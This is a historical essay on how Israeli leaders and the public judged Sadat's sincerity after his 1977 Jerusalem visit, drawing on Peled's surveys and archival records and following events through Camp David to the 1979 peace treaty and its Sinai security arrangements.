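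Most of Sadat's losses would have hurt Egypt as much if it were hostile as if it wanted peace, so they were weak evidence of his aims. The quarrel with Syria was an exception. Egypt and Syria had attacked together in 1973, forcing Israel to divide its army between two fronts, and an Egypt planning another war would have wanted Assad's help again. An Egypt seeking a settlement needed him much less, since he opposed separate talks over Sinai. Syria's day of mourning was therefore better evidence of Sadat's intentions than his foreign minister's resignation, and Israelis knew about it before he reached the Knesset.

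A suspicious Israeli officer could still object that Egypt's rift with its allies might be brief or staged, since Egypt and Syria had fallen out over the 1975 disengagement agreement and made up the next year. That objection was hard to answer in November 1977, but it became weaker in December, when Sadat broke with five Arab governments at once, and much weaker a year later, when he turned down their money.

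## How Israeli leaders and the public changed their minds

Gur, the chief of staff, was one of these suspicious officers. On 15 November, the day the Knesset approved the invitation, the newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* published an interview in which he discussed whether the visit could be a cover for war. i24NEWS quotes him as warning the public not to "get carried away with too much enthusiasm". Gur had given the interview without authorisation. Shoufani writes that Weizman, the defence minister, reprimanded him but did not dismiss him.

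Politicians were more polite than Gur but not much more trusting. Yigal Allon, a former Labour minister, said Sadat would have to explain, if he came, why he had once been ready to sacrifice a million soldiers for the lost land. On 18 November, the day before Sadat landed, the newspaper *Davar* asked members of the Knesset what they wanted to tell him. One thought the trip might be a successful propaganda manoeuvre, but still a good thing. Another did not think Sadat would come. Years later, an Israeli official told the i24NEWS writer that people had half expected Egyptian commandos to leap out of the plane and open fire.

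Dayan seems to have worried less that the visit was a trick than that it would produce nothing Israel could use. He told the cabinet that a meeting between Sadat and Begin could not replace full negotiations at Geneva. A few days later he said that if there were the slightest hope of a separate peace, Israel should respond at once and not wait for Geneva.

### What ministers concluded after meeting Sadat

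On 24 November Begin, his deputy Yigael Yadin, Weizman and Dayan told the cabinet about their meetings with the Egyptians. According to the Israel State Archives' summary of the minutes, they had the impression that the Egyptians genuinely wanted an agreement. Begin and Yadin agreed that the desire for peace was real "so far as they could make out", in the Archives' wording.

Dayan had sounded much cooler in public the day before. At a press conference he said "God forbid" that Israel should give practical weight to Sadat's promise of no more war and lower its guard. When a reporter asked how this fit with Begin's calling the promise momentous, Dayan told him to ask Begin, JTA reported. Dayan's two statements are compatible, because Egypt could sincerely want an agreement and still go to war if it failed to get one. Dayan thought Sadat had kept that option.

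Weizman explained his own reasons to the army's General Staff on 28 November. He thought Sadat was unhappy with the state of Egypt's army and still resented Israel's 1973 crossing of the Suez Canal, since the first person Sadat had looked for on arrival was Ariel Sharon, who led it. Weizman also did not expect Sadat to rush into another war after moving a million Egyptians back to the towns along the canal. Ynetnews' *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions*, which reports this meeting and an earlier one, adds Weizman's caveat that a man who had started one war could start another. The Jerusalem Post reports that he also pointed to Egypt's break with Moscow and its new ties to Washington.

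Most of this reasoning concerns Egypt's interests. Israeli intelligence knew about the canal towns and the break with Moscow before Sadat landed, and neither depends on what he risked or lost by making the trip. But Weizman did learn from meeting Sadat. He told the officers that Sadat spoke differently about the Palestinians in private than in public and cared less about them than his speech implied. This information about the terms Egypt might accept was more useful to a negotiator than a general impression of sincerity.

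### The generals' argument

The General Staff first discussed the visit on the morning of 22 November, at a meeting where the generals were divided. Every general present had fought in the 1973 war, and they advised caution towards Sadat, who had started it, according to the Israeli military's own summary, the IDF Archives' *Egypt's President Sadat visit in Israel, November 1977*.

Shlomo Gazit, the head of military intelligence, had wondered whether the visit was a deception, but he described Sadat's message as a sincere offer of coexistence and thought it took courage to make it in front of the Arab world. He also admitted that his branch knew very little about the private talks. Moshe Levi, who led the central command, complained that Sadat had offered to end the state of war without mentioning peace. Rafael Eitan, the deputy chief of staff, was more hopeful. He said that Israel had direct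 and open negotiations for the first time and should see what came of them.

Avigdor Ben-Gal, the northern commander, called the two Knesset speeches a dialogue of the deaf. He considered Sadat's arrival a sincere step, a breakthrough, and the only flexible move so far. He blamed Begin for answering it with a traditional speech and failing to see the opportunity.

Gur told the meeting that the instruction to prepare for war had come from the defence ministry, several ministers and many members of the Knesset. Ynetnews and the IDF Archives both translate it as an order to ready the "war reserve stores" units, which keep the equipment that reservists use when the army calls them up. The Jerusalem Post translates it as an order to prepare brigades, which would be a bigger step. The people behind the order could have wanted it without thinking Sadat was lying. Sadat and Begin had just publicly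 announced incompatible terms, and even an Egypt that preferred peace might fight if the talks failed.

The ministers who had talked with Sadat at length were more convinced than the generals, most of whom had not. The contact explanation predicts this difference, but Ben-Gal and Eitan thought well of the visit even though neither had talked privately with Sadat.

### Belief without concessions

The cabinet heard these favourable impressions on 24 November but decided not to change its policy. Begin told reporters afterwards that Israel's position on the Palestinians had not changed. Ministers from Yadin's centrist party, the Democratic Movement for Change, pressed for some Israeli initiative, and the justice minister, Shmuel Tamir, argued that Israel had to keep up the momentum. But Dayan had already ruled out a gesture in return, saying it would only make trouble for Sadat, whom other Arabs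 were accusing of selling out.

Opposition leaders were no more willing to give up land. When Sadat met the Knesset's parties on 21 November, every Zionist group refused to return to the 1967 borders or to accept a Palestinian state. Rabin, who had commanded the army in 1967, told Sadat he could not accept a solution that would force a future chief of staff to plan Israel's defence from those borders.

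One reason was how Israelis explained the visit. Shoufani found a general feeling, before and after the visit, that Sadat had no choice but to come. Likud, Begin's party, credited its own firmness, and Labour credited the policies of its former governments. Geula Cohen, a Likud member of the Knesset, said that Sadat's coming while Begin was prime minister proved "it doesn't pay to be moderate". People who thought this way could fully believe that Sadat wanted peace and still see no reason to reward him, because if toughness had brought him to Jerusalem, more of it might bring better terms.

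Some Israelis went further and said they would trust Sadat only if he accepted Israel's terms. Moshe Nissim of Likud said he would believe in a readiness for peace, not just a wish for it, only when Egypt agreed that Israel could not live with the pre-1967 boundaries. No costly signal short of giving up the disputed land could have satisfied him.

Sharon, then the agriculture minister, responded to the prospect of peace by building settlements faster. The Wilson Center's *An American Journalist Looks Back*, by John Martin, who covered the visit for ABC News, quotes Sharon's memoir. Sharon wrote that the momentum towards agreement was unstoppable from the moment Sadat arrived, and that this was the main reason for the rapid pace of his settlement plan. By his own count, he established 64 settlements in the West Bank over the next four years. His stronger belief that peace was coming made him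 less accommodating, because he wanted the settlements in place before an agreement could prevent them.

Begin was already more flexible about Sinai before the visit. *War and peace within the Israeli Right, 1970–1978* argues that he decided fairly quickly on a far-reaching withdrawal and, after winning the 1977 election, sent Sadat preliminary messages that he was ready for one. The visit therefore coincided with a clear change in how Israeli ministers saw Sadat's aims, but their positions on land changed much less that month.

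### Peled's surveys

The Israeli public's views can be traced more closely than the cabinet's because researchers in Jerusalem had polled the public regularly since before the 1967 war. By the late 1970s they were interviewing 500 to 600 people, usually every week or two. Tsiyona Peled's *Public Opinion in Israel* (1979) draws on the surveys from October 1977 to June 1979. Interviewers visited Jewish adults at home in Jerusalem, Haifa, Beersheba and greater Tel Aviv, so the results leave out Israel's Arab citizens and most small towns. Occasional surveys elsewhere suggested that rural Jews held similar views.

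The table gives the percentage of people who held each view.

| Interviews | Events | Egypt is interested in peace | Israel's situation is good | The government is handling things well | In a good mood most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–31 October 1977 | Before the announcement | No reading | 22 | 55 | 40 |
| 9–11 November | Sadat speaks on the evening of the 9th | No reading | 24 | 62 | 37 |
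| 16–20 November | Sadat accepts on the 17th and lands on the 19th | 82 | 44 | 75 | 43 |
| 21–23 November | Just after the visit | 94 | 55 | 81 | 61 |
| 18–19 January 1978 | The talks collapse | 53 | 31 | 62 | 45 |

Peled dates the survey of 9–11 November to just before the announcement. But Sadat had made his offer to the Egyptian parliament by the evening of 9 November, so Peled must mean the confirmation of the visit a week later. Only the October survey was clearly taken before Sadat's speech. Peled also places the survey of 16–20 November before the visit, but it overlapped with the visit's first day.

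There is no polling from before the announcement on the most important question, whether Israelis thought Egypt wanted peace, so nobody can say how many of them Sadat convinced, and he cannot be credited with all of the 82 percent. The number was probably large, though. Peled writes of a deep and lasting fear that the Arabs' real aim was to destroy Israel, whatever they said about the occupied territories. Just after the visit, JTA wrote that Sadat's greatest achievement was making the Israelis believe in him, and that the common saying "You can never trust an Arab" no longer sounded valid.

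With samples of this size, chance alone can produce a difference of about six points between two surveys, so the changes between October and 9–11 November are small or doubtful. The cost explanation predicts this, but an Israeli who thought the speech was rhetoric would not have reacted to it either.

Between October and the visit's aftermath, the share of Israelis who thought the country's situation was good rose by 33 points, 22 of them by the survey of 16–20 November. Approval of the government rose by 26 points, 20 of them by the same survey. Mood improved by 21 points, but only three of those came by the end of that survey, and the other 18 came with the visit. Israelis therefore changed their judgements largely when they heard that Sadat was coming, while their mood improved mainly after they had seen him.

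John Martin's interviews in Tel Aviv give some idea of how seeing Sadat affected Israelis. A teacher of Hebrew to immigrants told Martin that classes had stopped so the students could watch a man they had been taught to hate. She said he "was a human being suddenly" and that she saw the children change from one day to the next. A young man in the crowd outside a television shop was less impressed, because neither leader had said they had achieved anything. Ten years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Events Fail to Live Up to Sadat's Initiative* reported that Israelis who had been there compared the mood to the exaltation at the founding of the state.

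During Sadat's visit, the share of Israelis who believed that Egypt wanted peace rose from 82 to 94 percent. That is only 12 points, but the most it could have risen was 18, so the visit removed about two thirds of the remaining doubt. The news that he was coming and his presence both seem to have mattered, but the figures don't clearly show which mattered more.

### The fall by January

Eight weeks later only 53 percent of Israelis believed that Egypt wanted peace. Peled reports no survey between 23 November and 18 January, so belief may have declined steadily or dropped all at once when Sadat broke off the talks on 18 January.

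Press reports suggest that it had begun to fall earlier. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Average Israeli is Confused* (1978), dated the same day, describes confidence in Sadat as already shaken by his public comments, including recent interviews in which he had accused Israel of failing to reciprocate and warned that he might have to take "another stand". Israelis wondered which was the real Sadat. Hawks argued that a lasting settlement could not depend on the goodwill of one Arab leader, and even moderates were beginning to think Israel had to take a hard line. Israelis were also confused about their own government, which was offering to return nearly all of Sinai while Sharon urged new settlements there.

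A survey of this kind does not measure how firmly people hold a belief. Many of the 94 percent may have been only just persuaded in November, and if so, a few hostile interviews would have been enough to change their answer. The 41-point fall shows that many Israelis did change their answer, but each of them may have become only a little less convinced.

Pollsters also asked whether people trusted Sadat's declaration that he wanted real peace. The share who did fell from 87 percent in the first reading to 44 percent in the second. It fell at least as much as the share who thought Egypt was interested in peace, which is evidence against the idea that Israelis had come to trust Sadat personally after watching him and doubted only his country. However, many people may have taken "real peace" as a bigger promise than an interest in peace.

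Israelis' belief in Egypt's peaceful intent partly recovered during 1978, reaching a high of 69 percent before October. It fell again, to 50 percent, at some point between the Camp David summit that September and Carter's trip to the region in March 1979. In the last survey, taken after the two countries had signed the treaty, it was 73 percent. Israelis seem to have revised their view of Egypt's intentions according to how well the talks were going.

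Approval of the government rose and fell similarly, from 81 percent just after the visit to 44 before Camp David, 66 after it and 41 in the last survey. Few Israelis blamed Begin for the deadlock, however. On 1 September 1978, about ten months after the visit, the CIA reported a telephone poll by the Dahaf organisation in which 62 percent were satisfied with his performance. The agency thought Sadat's public demands for withdrawal had strengthened a view, already held by many Israelis, that he was the one blocking progress.

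### Opinion about land

The Israeli public believed that Sadat was sincere, but its opposition to a Palestinian state, which he had asked for in the Knesset, hardly changed. In every survey in which Peled reports the question, between 86 and 92 percent of people thought that such a state would endanger Israel.

Most Israelis were also unwilling to give up all the occupied land. JTA's *Majority of Israelis Opposed to Withdrawal from Occupied Territories* reports a national poll taken just before Sadat broke off the January talks. In it, 71 percent opposed total withdrawal, even in exchange for peace treaties with the Arab states, and 72 percent opposed leaving the settlements around Rafah, in northern Sinai, outside Israeli sovereignty. No comparable poll question survives from the week of the visit. Israelis may have been more willing to give up land in late November, but if so, that willingness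 had faded by January.

Israelis were more willing to give up part of the West Bank than all of it. When asked what Israel should concede for peace with Jordan, only 5 percent chose complete withdrawal from the West Bank. Another 28 percent would withdraw from a substantial part of it and 44 percent from a small part, so 77 percent favoured some withdrawal. In the Dahaf poll that summer, more than 60 percent would return some of the West Bank in return for an agreement with Egypt at Camp David. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but in both cases a majority was willing to compromise on territory that Begin considered part of the Jewish homeland.

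Opinion on the Sinai settlements then reversed. At Camp David, Begin accepted an agreement that required Israel to evacuate them, and Peled found that 70 percent of the public supported the evacuation. Seventy-five percent thought the agreement's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. People still worried about land, since 60 percent expected the evacuation to set a precedent for settlements in the Jordan Valley, and 40 percent expected the same for the Golan Heights.

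The January and September polls used different wording to ask about the settlements, but wording alone can hardly explain a swing this large. The swing also did not follow the change in trust, since far more Israelis believed that Egypt wanted peace in November 1977 than in the summer of 1978. They accepted the loss of the settlements when there was a definite agreement that their own prime minister had signed.

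In January most voters were less willing to give up the Rafah settlements than Begin turned out to be in September, and they then followed his lead. This weakens the argument that Sadat regained Sinai by winning over Israeli voters, who then pushed Begin to make concessions. The visit may still have made Begin's decision easier to defend, since a public that had never believed Egypt was sincere might not have accepted a withdrawal from Sinai under any prime minister.

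### Hawks and the Iran deal experiments

The cost explanation assumes that a costly act carries much the same information for everyone who sees it. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this with two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. People tended to accept signals that fit their existing view of the world and dismiss the rest, which psychologists call motivated scepticism. Those who needed reassurance least changed their beliefs most, so costly signals drove Americans further apart.

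Israelis probably did not react in this way. If they had, doves would have embraced Sadat in November 1977 and hawks would have gone on suspecting him. Peled does not break down belief in Egypt by political outlook, but only 6 percent of the people surveyed after the visit did not believe that Egypt wanted peace. Likud had won about a third of the vote that May, so even if all of these doubters had voted Likud, roughly four out of five Likud voters would still have believed that Egypt wanted peace.

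Peled did find that hawks approved of the government's dovish actions, and that doves approved of them even though a right-wing coalition took them. This finding concerns support for Begin, and a hawk could support his diplomacy without trusting Sadat. But it suggests why the Israeli case differed from the American one. Israel's most prominent hawk had invited Sadat and was praising his courage. A Likud voter could therefore believe in the visit without breaking with his own party, while an American conservative who believed in the Iran deal had to agree with President Obama.

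Believing in Sadat was also easier in November, when nobody had yet asked Israelis to give anything up. Kertzer and colleagues' experiments may better describe the following January, when some hawks returned to their old arguments, as the experiments would predict. JTA reported that moderates were hardening their positions too, which fits the experiments less well. Without a breakdown of the 53 percent, nobody can tell whether Israelis had polarised or had all become less hopeful.

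### Cost, surprise and the state of the talks

The cost explanation does not easily account for the rapid fall. Everything Sadat had sacrificed by November was still lost in January, and he had since broken with five more Arab governments. His threatening interviews and his decision to break off the talks did give Israelis some new evidence against him. But they had known since the Knesset speech that he demanded complete withdrawal, and an Egypt that sincerely wanted peace on those terms might well have walked out when it did not get them. If the public had been weighing his losses carefully, this quarrel should not have cut belief that Egypt wanted peace almost in half.

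Sadat's later sacrifices also had little visible effect. Peled's surveys show no jump in belief after he turned down Arab money in November 1978. Some of the gloomiest readings of the whole period came that winter, when only 13 percent of Israelis thought the country's situation was good.

Surprise explains the mood of November 1977 much better. The share of Israelis in good spirits fell from 61 percent to 45 percent by January 1978 and was 39 percent in June 1979, about where it had been before Sadat's speech. In May 1979 Sadat visited Israel again, this time Beersheba in the south, as Israel was returning the Sinai town of El Arish to Egypt. Peled found no discernible effect on public opinion, as if such events had become routine. If meeting or watching the Egyptian president were enough to reassure people, the second visit should have had some effect. But it was no longer a surprise, and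 it added little to the risks and losses Sadat had already accepted.

In the last survey, 73 percent again thought that Egypt wanted peace, although the national mood was much lower. Surprise does not explain this difference, because nothing as astonishing as the first visit had happened since. Peled attributes the loss of optimism after 1977 partly to the difficulty of the negotiations and partly to the unprecedented visit, which made everything later seem pale. The negotiations also account for the recovery, because the treaty they produced gave Israelis a new reason to think well of Egypt's intentions that owed little to their memories of November.

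In the last surveys, only 52 percent of Israelis believed that Egypt would keep its commitment to confine the conflict to politics. At least a fifth therefore thought that Egypt wanted peace but did not expect it to keep its word.

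## From Jerusalem to Camp David and the peace treaty

Begin had similar doubts. On 17 December 1977, less than a month after the visit, he told Carter that Israel could not rely completely on Sadat's promise of no more war, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. He said that he was not suspicious of Sadat, but that Sadat was mortal, nobody knew who would succeed him, and Egyptian troops could reach the Israeli town of Ashkelon within hours if Israel left Sinai. The negotiators spent the next fifteen months looking for terms that would protect Israel even if a later Egyptian president wanted war.

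### Begin's two plans

Begin had brought two proposals to Washington. Carter summarised the one for Sinai in *Message From President Carter to British Prime Minister Callaghan*. Under it, Israel would withdraw to the international border in two stages, Egyptian troops would stay west of the passes, and the United Nations would have a presence at Sharm el-Sheikh. Special arrangements would protect the Israeli settlements in the north.

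Begin told Carter that he had given up the strip of land down to Sharm el-Sheikh, which three earlier governments had meant to keep, because Sadat had said he could not transfer any part of Sinai to Israel. "I believe him," Begin said. So the visit helped produce at least one Israeli concession. But Begin's belief was about the least Sadat could accept, which a negotiator would want to know even if Egypt were hostile.

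The other proposal concerned the West Bank and Gaza. In *Self-rule for Palestinian Arabs, Residents of Judea, Samaria, and the Gaza District*, Begin (1977) offered to abolish the military government and let residents elect an eleven-member council to run schools, health, housing and other local services. Israel would remain responsible for security and public order, and Israelis could go on buying land and settling there. Israel kept its claim to sovereignty but proposed to leave the question open, with a review of the arrangement after five years.

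Carter thought this a serious step but asked what self-rule would mean if an Israeli governor could cancel it at will. Begin admitted that the governor could legally take back the council's powers, but said Israel had no intention of doing so. He was asking Palestinians to rely on his word while explaining to Carter why Israel could not rely on Sadat's. He also wanted Carter to call the proposals a fair basis for negotiation, but Carter declined.

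### Ismailia

Begin took both plans to Sadat at Ismailia, on the Suez Canal, on 25 December. Sadat had hoped for a grand gesture in return for his own, such as a promise to withdraw from all the territory Israel took in 1967. The Center for Israel Education describes him as severely disappointed.

His first account of the meeting was milder. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, Eilts reports that Sadat was sombre but guardedly satisfied. Begin had told him that the Israeli cabinet accepted the international border. Sadat had refused to let Israel keep its settlements or two airfields in Sinai. He had offered diplomatic relations, trade and open borders as part of a full settlement, although in April he had told Carter that these would take years. But he would not write them into a treaty, because that would make them look imposed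 by Israel. The Israelis would have to take his word, and he thought he had amply shown that he kept it.

Sadat and Begin could not agree about the Palestinians. Egypt wanted self-determination for them, which Begin rejected because it would lead to a Palestinian state. The two men settled for reading out both positions at a press conference. JTA's *Begin, Sadat Pledge to Continue Peace Momentum* reports that Sadat paused for about ten seconds before saying "Judea", part of Begin's name for the West Bank. The two leaders left the unsolved problems to a political committee in Jerusalem, under the foreign ministers, and a military committee in Cairo, under the defence ministers.

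By February Sadat remembered Ismailia as his first disillusionment. He told Carter he had thought Begin was joking about wanting to keep the settlements until he asked Weizman, who said Begin was "unfortunately" serious. Eilts's telegram is better evidence of how Sadat felt at Ismailia, because by February the talks had failed and Sadat wanted Carter to blame Begin.

The leaders also found that they had misunderstood each other in Jerusalem. Begin had come away believing that no Egyptian soldiers would go beyond the Sinai passes, and he had built his plan on a demilitarised zone 180 to 200 kilometres wide. Sadat said he had promised only to keep his main forces out. Carter called it an honest difference of interpretation. The conversation had encouraged both men, but they had no agreed text recording what Sadat had promised.

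### The political committee collapses

The settlements soon became the main dispute over Sinai. In early January the Israeli cabinet refused to authorise new ones there but decided to strengthen existing ones. Sadat nearly kept his delegation at home, and sent it mainly because Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, was travelling to Jerusalem for the talks.

On 18 January Sadat ordered the delegation back to Cairo. According to JTA's *Hope Persists, However, That Recall Does Not Mean the End* (1978), the news came only two hours after the committee had agreed to meet again the next morning, and the Egyptian negotiators seemed surprised too. Muhammad Ibrahim Kamel, who had become foreign minister after Fahmy and Riad resigned, gave Begin several reasons for the recall, including Israel's public statements, its negotiating positions and a dinner toast by Begin that had embarrassed him. Begin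 responded by listing insults from the Egyptian side, including a newspaper that had called him a Shylock.

The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance's Delegation to the White House* reports that Begin called the recall a whim. Vance's team saw no crisis in the negotiations that would explain it. Sadat told Vance by telephone that he might have made a mistake but had gone too far to reverse it at once. Sadat agreed to Carter's request to let the military committee continue.

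The walkout damaged what the visit had achieved. Many Israelis now thought Sadat was trying to pressure them through Washington, as *Haaretz* had suspected in November, and they rallied behind Begin. Sadat complained to Carter that the Israelis were behaving "as if I had never gone to Jerusalem".

Two days after the recall, Sadat described to Vance a bargain close to the one he eventually got. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 20 January, he said he would accept demilitarised zones, limits on weapons, early-warning stations and any other measure on Egyptian soil that reassured Israel, provided that Israel withdrew and Egypt lost no land or sovereignty.

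### Deadlock and the invitation

Carter invited Sadat to the United States in February, partly to stop him from abandoning the talks. Carter and his vice president, Walter Mondale, warned that if Egypt quit the talks, Americans would stop asking what Begin had done in return for Sadat's visit to Jerusalem.

Begin came to Washington in March, shortly after Palestinian gunmen had killed more than thirty Israelis on the coastal road and Israel had invaded southern Lebanon. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 21 March records Carter telling him that Sadat no longer insisted on a fully independent Palestinian state or on complete withdrawal from the West Bank. Carter added that Sadat would sign a treaty even if Jordan stayed out, once he and Begin had agreed on a declaration of principles. Begin asked why this was not in the Egyptian drafts. He would not commit to leaving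 any of the West Bank, and Dayan warned that if Sadat insisted on removing every settlement and airfield, Israel might withdraw its offer to return to the old border.

Sadat conceded a good deal privately through Carter, because doing so in public would have confirmed what other Arab governments already accused him of. Begin therefore heard of the concessions only second-hand, while the drafts in front of him still contained the old demands.

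The foreign ministers met again in July at Leeds Castle in England, where Dayan made a small concession. In a paper he described as his personal view, he told Vance that Israel would discuss sovereignty over the West Bank and Gaza after five years of self-rule. The cabinet adopted this position on 23 July. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance found common elements in the two sides' plans for those five years but a fundamental difference about what should follow.

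At the same meeting, the Israeli cabinet rejected a suggestion Sadat had made to Weizman in Salzburg ten days earlier, that Israel hand over the town of El Arish and the monastery of Saint Catherine in Sinai as a gesture before any treaty. Begin insisted on sending a formal refusal, according to the Israel State Archives, and Egypt then expelled the Israeli military mission that had been in Cairo since January. Eight months after his visit to Jerusalem, Sadat was still hoping for a unilateral concession that Begin would not make.

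Carter decided that only the leaders could settle the matter, and on 3 August he invited both to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. The Center for Israel Education's *Egyptian President Sadat Says Agreement with Israel Urgently Needed* estimates that negotiators had drafted about 80 percent of the eventual accords as key points before the summit, with senior State Department officials doing much of the writing. The rest included the questions that no one else had been able to resolve.

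### Thirteen days at Camp David

The summit began on 5 September 1978. Begin would have counted an agreement to continue talking as a partial success, but Carter wanted the principles settled before anyone went home. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Brzezinski Advises Carter on Camp David Strategy*, Carter's national security adviser recommends telling Begin and Sadat that their relations with the United States would suffer if they caused the talks to fail.

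Sadat opened with a paper that repeated Egypt's hardest demands. According to notes by Dayan's assistant, Rubinstein (1978), Carter had warned Begin a few minutes earlier that Begin would not be able to accept it. Carter later said that Sadat had also privately given him, but not Begin, a list of concessions to use when the time was right.

Carter, Begin and Sadat met on the second and third days at Camp David, but the arguments became so bitter that Carter then kept the other two apart, and they barely negotiated with each other again until the end. If personal contact had been enough to create trust, Begin and Sadat should have trusted each other more than any other Israeli and Egyptian did. After talking about ending war in November 1977, they now had to discuss particular villages and runways.

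Carter's team replaced direct bargaining with a single negotiating text. The Americans wrote a draft, showed it to each delegation separately, noted the objections and wrote another. They produced 23 versions of the framework for the West Bank and Gaza, and Carter drafted the Sinai agreement himself.

With a single text, each side only criticised an American document, and neither gave anything up until the last day, when each had to accept or reject the whole. In ordinary bargaining each side defends its own draft, so every change is a visible concession that the enemy can keep while asking for more. The single text suited Sadat particularly well because he had granted Israel acceptance in November without getting anything agreed in return, and had spent ten months trying to get something for it.

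Sadat came close to leaving over this problem. On 14 September Dayan told him that Israel would not give up the Sinai settlements, and the next day Sadat packed and asked for a helicopter. He feared that if he accepted the American draft and Israel did not, the Israelis would treat his concessions as the starting point for the next round of talks. Carter went to his cabin and warned him that leaving would end their friendship and harm relations between their countries. He also promised that if either side rejected any part of the agreement, none of the proposals would stand, and Sadat stayed. That same day Carter had written to both leaders to suggest a dignified way to close the talks, in a note published by the educational site DocsTeach.

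On 16 September, Begin agreed to let the Knesset decide, without party discipline, whether to evacuate the Sinai settlements. Before the summit he had told his delegation that there was a national consensus against evacuating them. By then, however, the Americans had offered to help build two airfields in the Negev desert to replace those in Sinai, and even Sharon had told Begin by telephone that he saw no military objection to removing the settlements. Begin also risked going home as the man who had refused peace with Egypt for the sake of a few thousand settlers.

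Begin also gained on the West Bank, where the text had become vague enough for him to sign without giving up Israel's claim to the territory. The interests view predicts this pattern. Trust may still have mattered, but nobody at Camp David asked Begin to give up the settlements on the basis of Sadat's good intentions.

Kamel, by contrast, opposed the bargain. On 11 September he had objected that the American draft did not call Israeli settlements illegal. Vance replied that Carter would mention the long-standing American view in a speech, according to the Center for Israel Education. Sadat kept tight control over his delegation and often ignored it. On the 16th Kamel told him that the agreement would lead to a separate peace and resigned, the third foreign minister Sadat had lost in ten months. Kamel kept his resignation quiet until the summit ended.

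The last crisis came on the final day. Carter had promised Sadat a letter restating the American position that East Jerusalem was occupied territory, and Begin said he would rather go home than sign alongside it. The Americans rewrote the letter so that it referred to earlier US statements at the United Nations without repeating them. Begin accepted this version after Carter brought him signed photographs for his grandchildren.

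### The two frameworks

Begin, Sadat and Carter signed two documents at the White House on 17 September.

*A Framework for Peace in the Middle East* dealt mainly with the West Bank and Gaza. Residents would elect a self-governing authority, the Israeli military government would withdraw, and Israeli troops would move to specified locations. A transitional period of up to five years would follow, and by its third year Egypt, Israel, Jordan and elected Palestinian representatives were to begin negotiating the territories' final status. Jordan and the Palestinians had not taken part in the summit, and the document set no penalty if they stayed out of the negotiations or if the talks failed.

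The other framework committed Egypt and Israel to conclude a peace treaty within three months. Israel would leave all of Sinai within two to three years of the treaty, and Egypt would establish full diplomatic relations after the first large withdrawal. Sadat had told Eilts in December that Israelis must take his word on diplomatic relations, but he now committed to them in writing.

The Sinai framework did not make Israel's withdrawal depend on progress in the West Bank, so in practice Egypt could recover its land even if the Palestinians got nothing. Sadat had told the Knesset that he would not make a separate peace, and he continued to deny that this was one.

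Begin defended the agreement before the Knesset, which approved it and the removal of the Sinai settlements by 84 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. Much of the support came from the Labour opposition. Moshe Arens, a leading member of Begin's party, voted against it, and Yitzhak Shamir, the speaker and a future prime minister, abstained.

Carter and Begin were already quarrelling about settlements in the West Bank. Carter believed that Begin had promised on the night of 16 September to build no new ones until the negotiations on Palestinian self-rule had finished. Begin said he had agreed to stop for only three months, while Egypt and Israel negotiated their treaty. In an Israeli record of the meeting, described by the Center for Israel Education, Begin says that Israel would establish perhaps one military settlement in the Jordan Valley during those three months. The record supports his version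 of the time limit, but an Israeli delegate wrote it and the Americans have not released theirs. Without a written freeze, Israel resumed building after the three months.

### Six more months

Treaty talks opened in Washington on 12 October, and the negotiators quickly settled most of the text. When the three-month deadline passed on 17 December, they had agreed on most of the documents but not the complete package.

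Sadat and Begin disagreed about how the treaty should relate to Palestinian elections and to Egypt's other obligations. Sadat wanted a date for the elections, so that he could tell other Arabs he had not abandoned them. Begin did not want a treaty that Egypt could suspend if the elections failed to happen. Israel also wanted Article 6 to say that the treaty overrode Egypt's other obligations, which included a promise to defend Arab states at war. Israelis needed to know whether Egypt would keep that promise or the treaty if Syria and Israel fought again. In a December debate the Knesset backed Begin almost unanimously. JTA's *Begin Defends Israel's Stand on Talks* quotes him as refusing to sign a treaty that Egyptian interpretations had emptied of its content.

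Events in Iran made both questions harder to postpone. The shah, an American ally who had supplied much of Israel's oil, fled in January 1979, when Israel was about to return the Sinai oil wells. Carter also badly wanted a success in the region, and in March he flew to Cairo and Jerusalem with no guarantee of an agreement. Begin told him that he could not sign immediately in any case, because he had promised the cabinet and the Knesset a debate first.

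Over six days Carter obtained the last concessions. Sadat gave up his request for Egyptian liaison officers in Gaza and accepted a one-year goal, rather than a binding date, for completing the self-rule talks. Begin accepted softer notes on Article 6. He also dropped his demand for special rights to Sinai oil, because Egypt would sell Israel oil on ordinary terms and the United States would guarantee Israel's supply for fifteen years. The United States also promised Israel about $3 billion, including money for the new airfields.

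The Knesset approved the treaty by 95 votes to 18. Carter, Sadat and Begin signed it in Washington on 26 March 1979, sixteen months after the visit.

### How the treaty reduced the need for trust

Begin had told Carter that Sadat's word could not protect Israel from Sadat's successor. The treaty dealt with this by limiting what an Egyptian army could do in Sinai, whoever commanded it. It divided the peninsula into three zones and added a much narrower fourth zone on the Israeli side.

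| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | From the canal to a line roughly 50 kilometres to the east | One Egyptian mechanised division, with up to 22,000 soldiers and 230 tanks |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions, with up to 4,000 soldiers and light weapons |
| C | Along the Israeli border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civil police and international monitors |
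| D | A strip a few kilometres wide inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 soldiers and no tanks |

Sadat had described something similar to Eilts the day after Ismailia, but he had wanted his main forces as far forward as the passes. The treaty allowed only one division across the canal. To attack, Egypt would have to move hundreds of tanks across more than 100 kilometres of desert, and Israel would see them and have the time to call up its reserves that it had lacked in October 1973.

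The *Egypt-Israel, Peace Treaty* required monitors to check the limits at least twice a month, and within 48 hours whenever either side asked for an extra inspection. Neither Egypt nor Israel could expel the monitors on its own, as Egypt had expelled United Nations troops from Sinai in May 1967, shortly before the war. The Soviet Union opposed a United Nations force for the treaty, so Egypt, Israel and the United States set up a separate one, the Multinational Force and Observers, which began work in April 1982.

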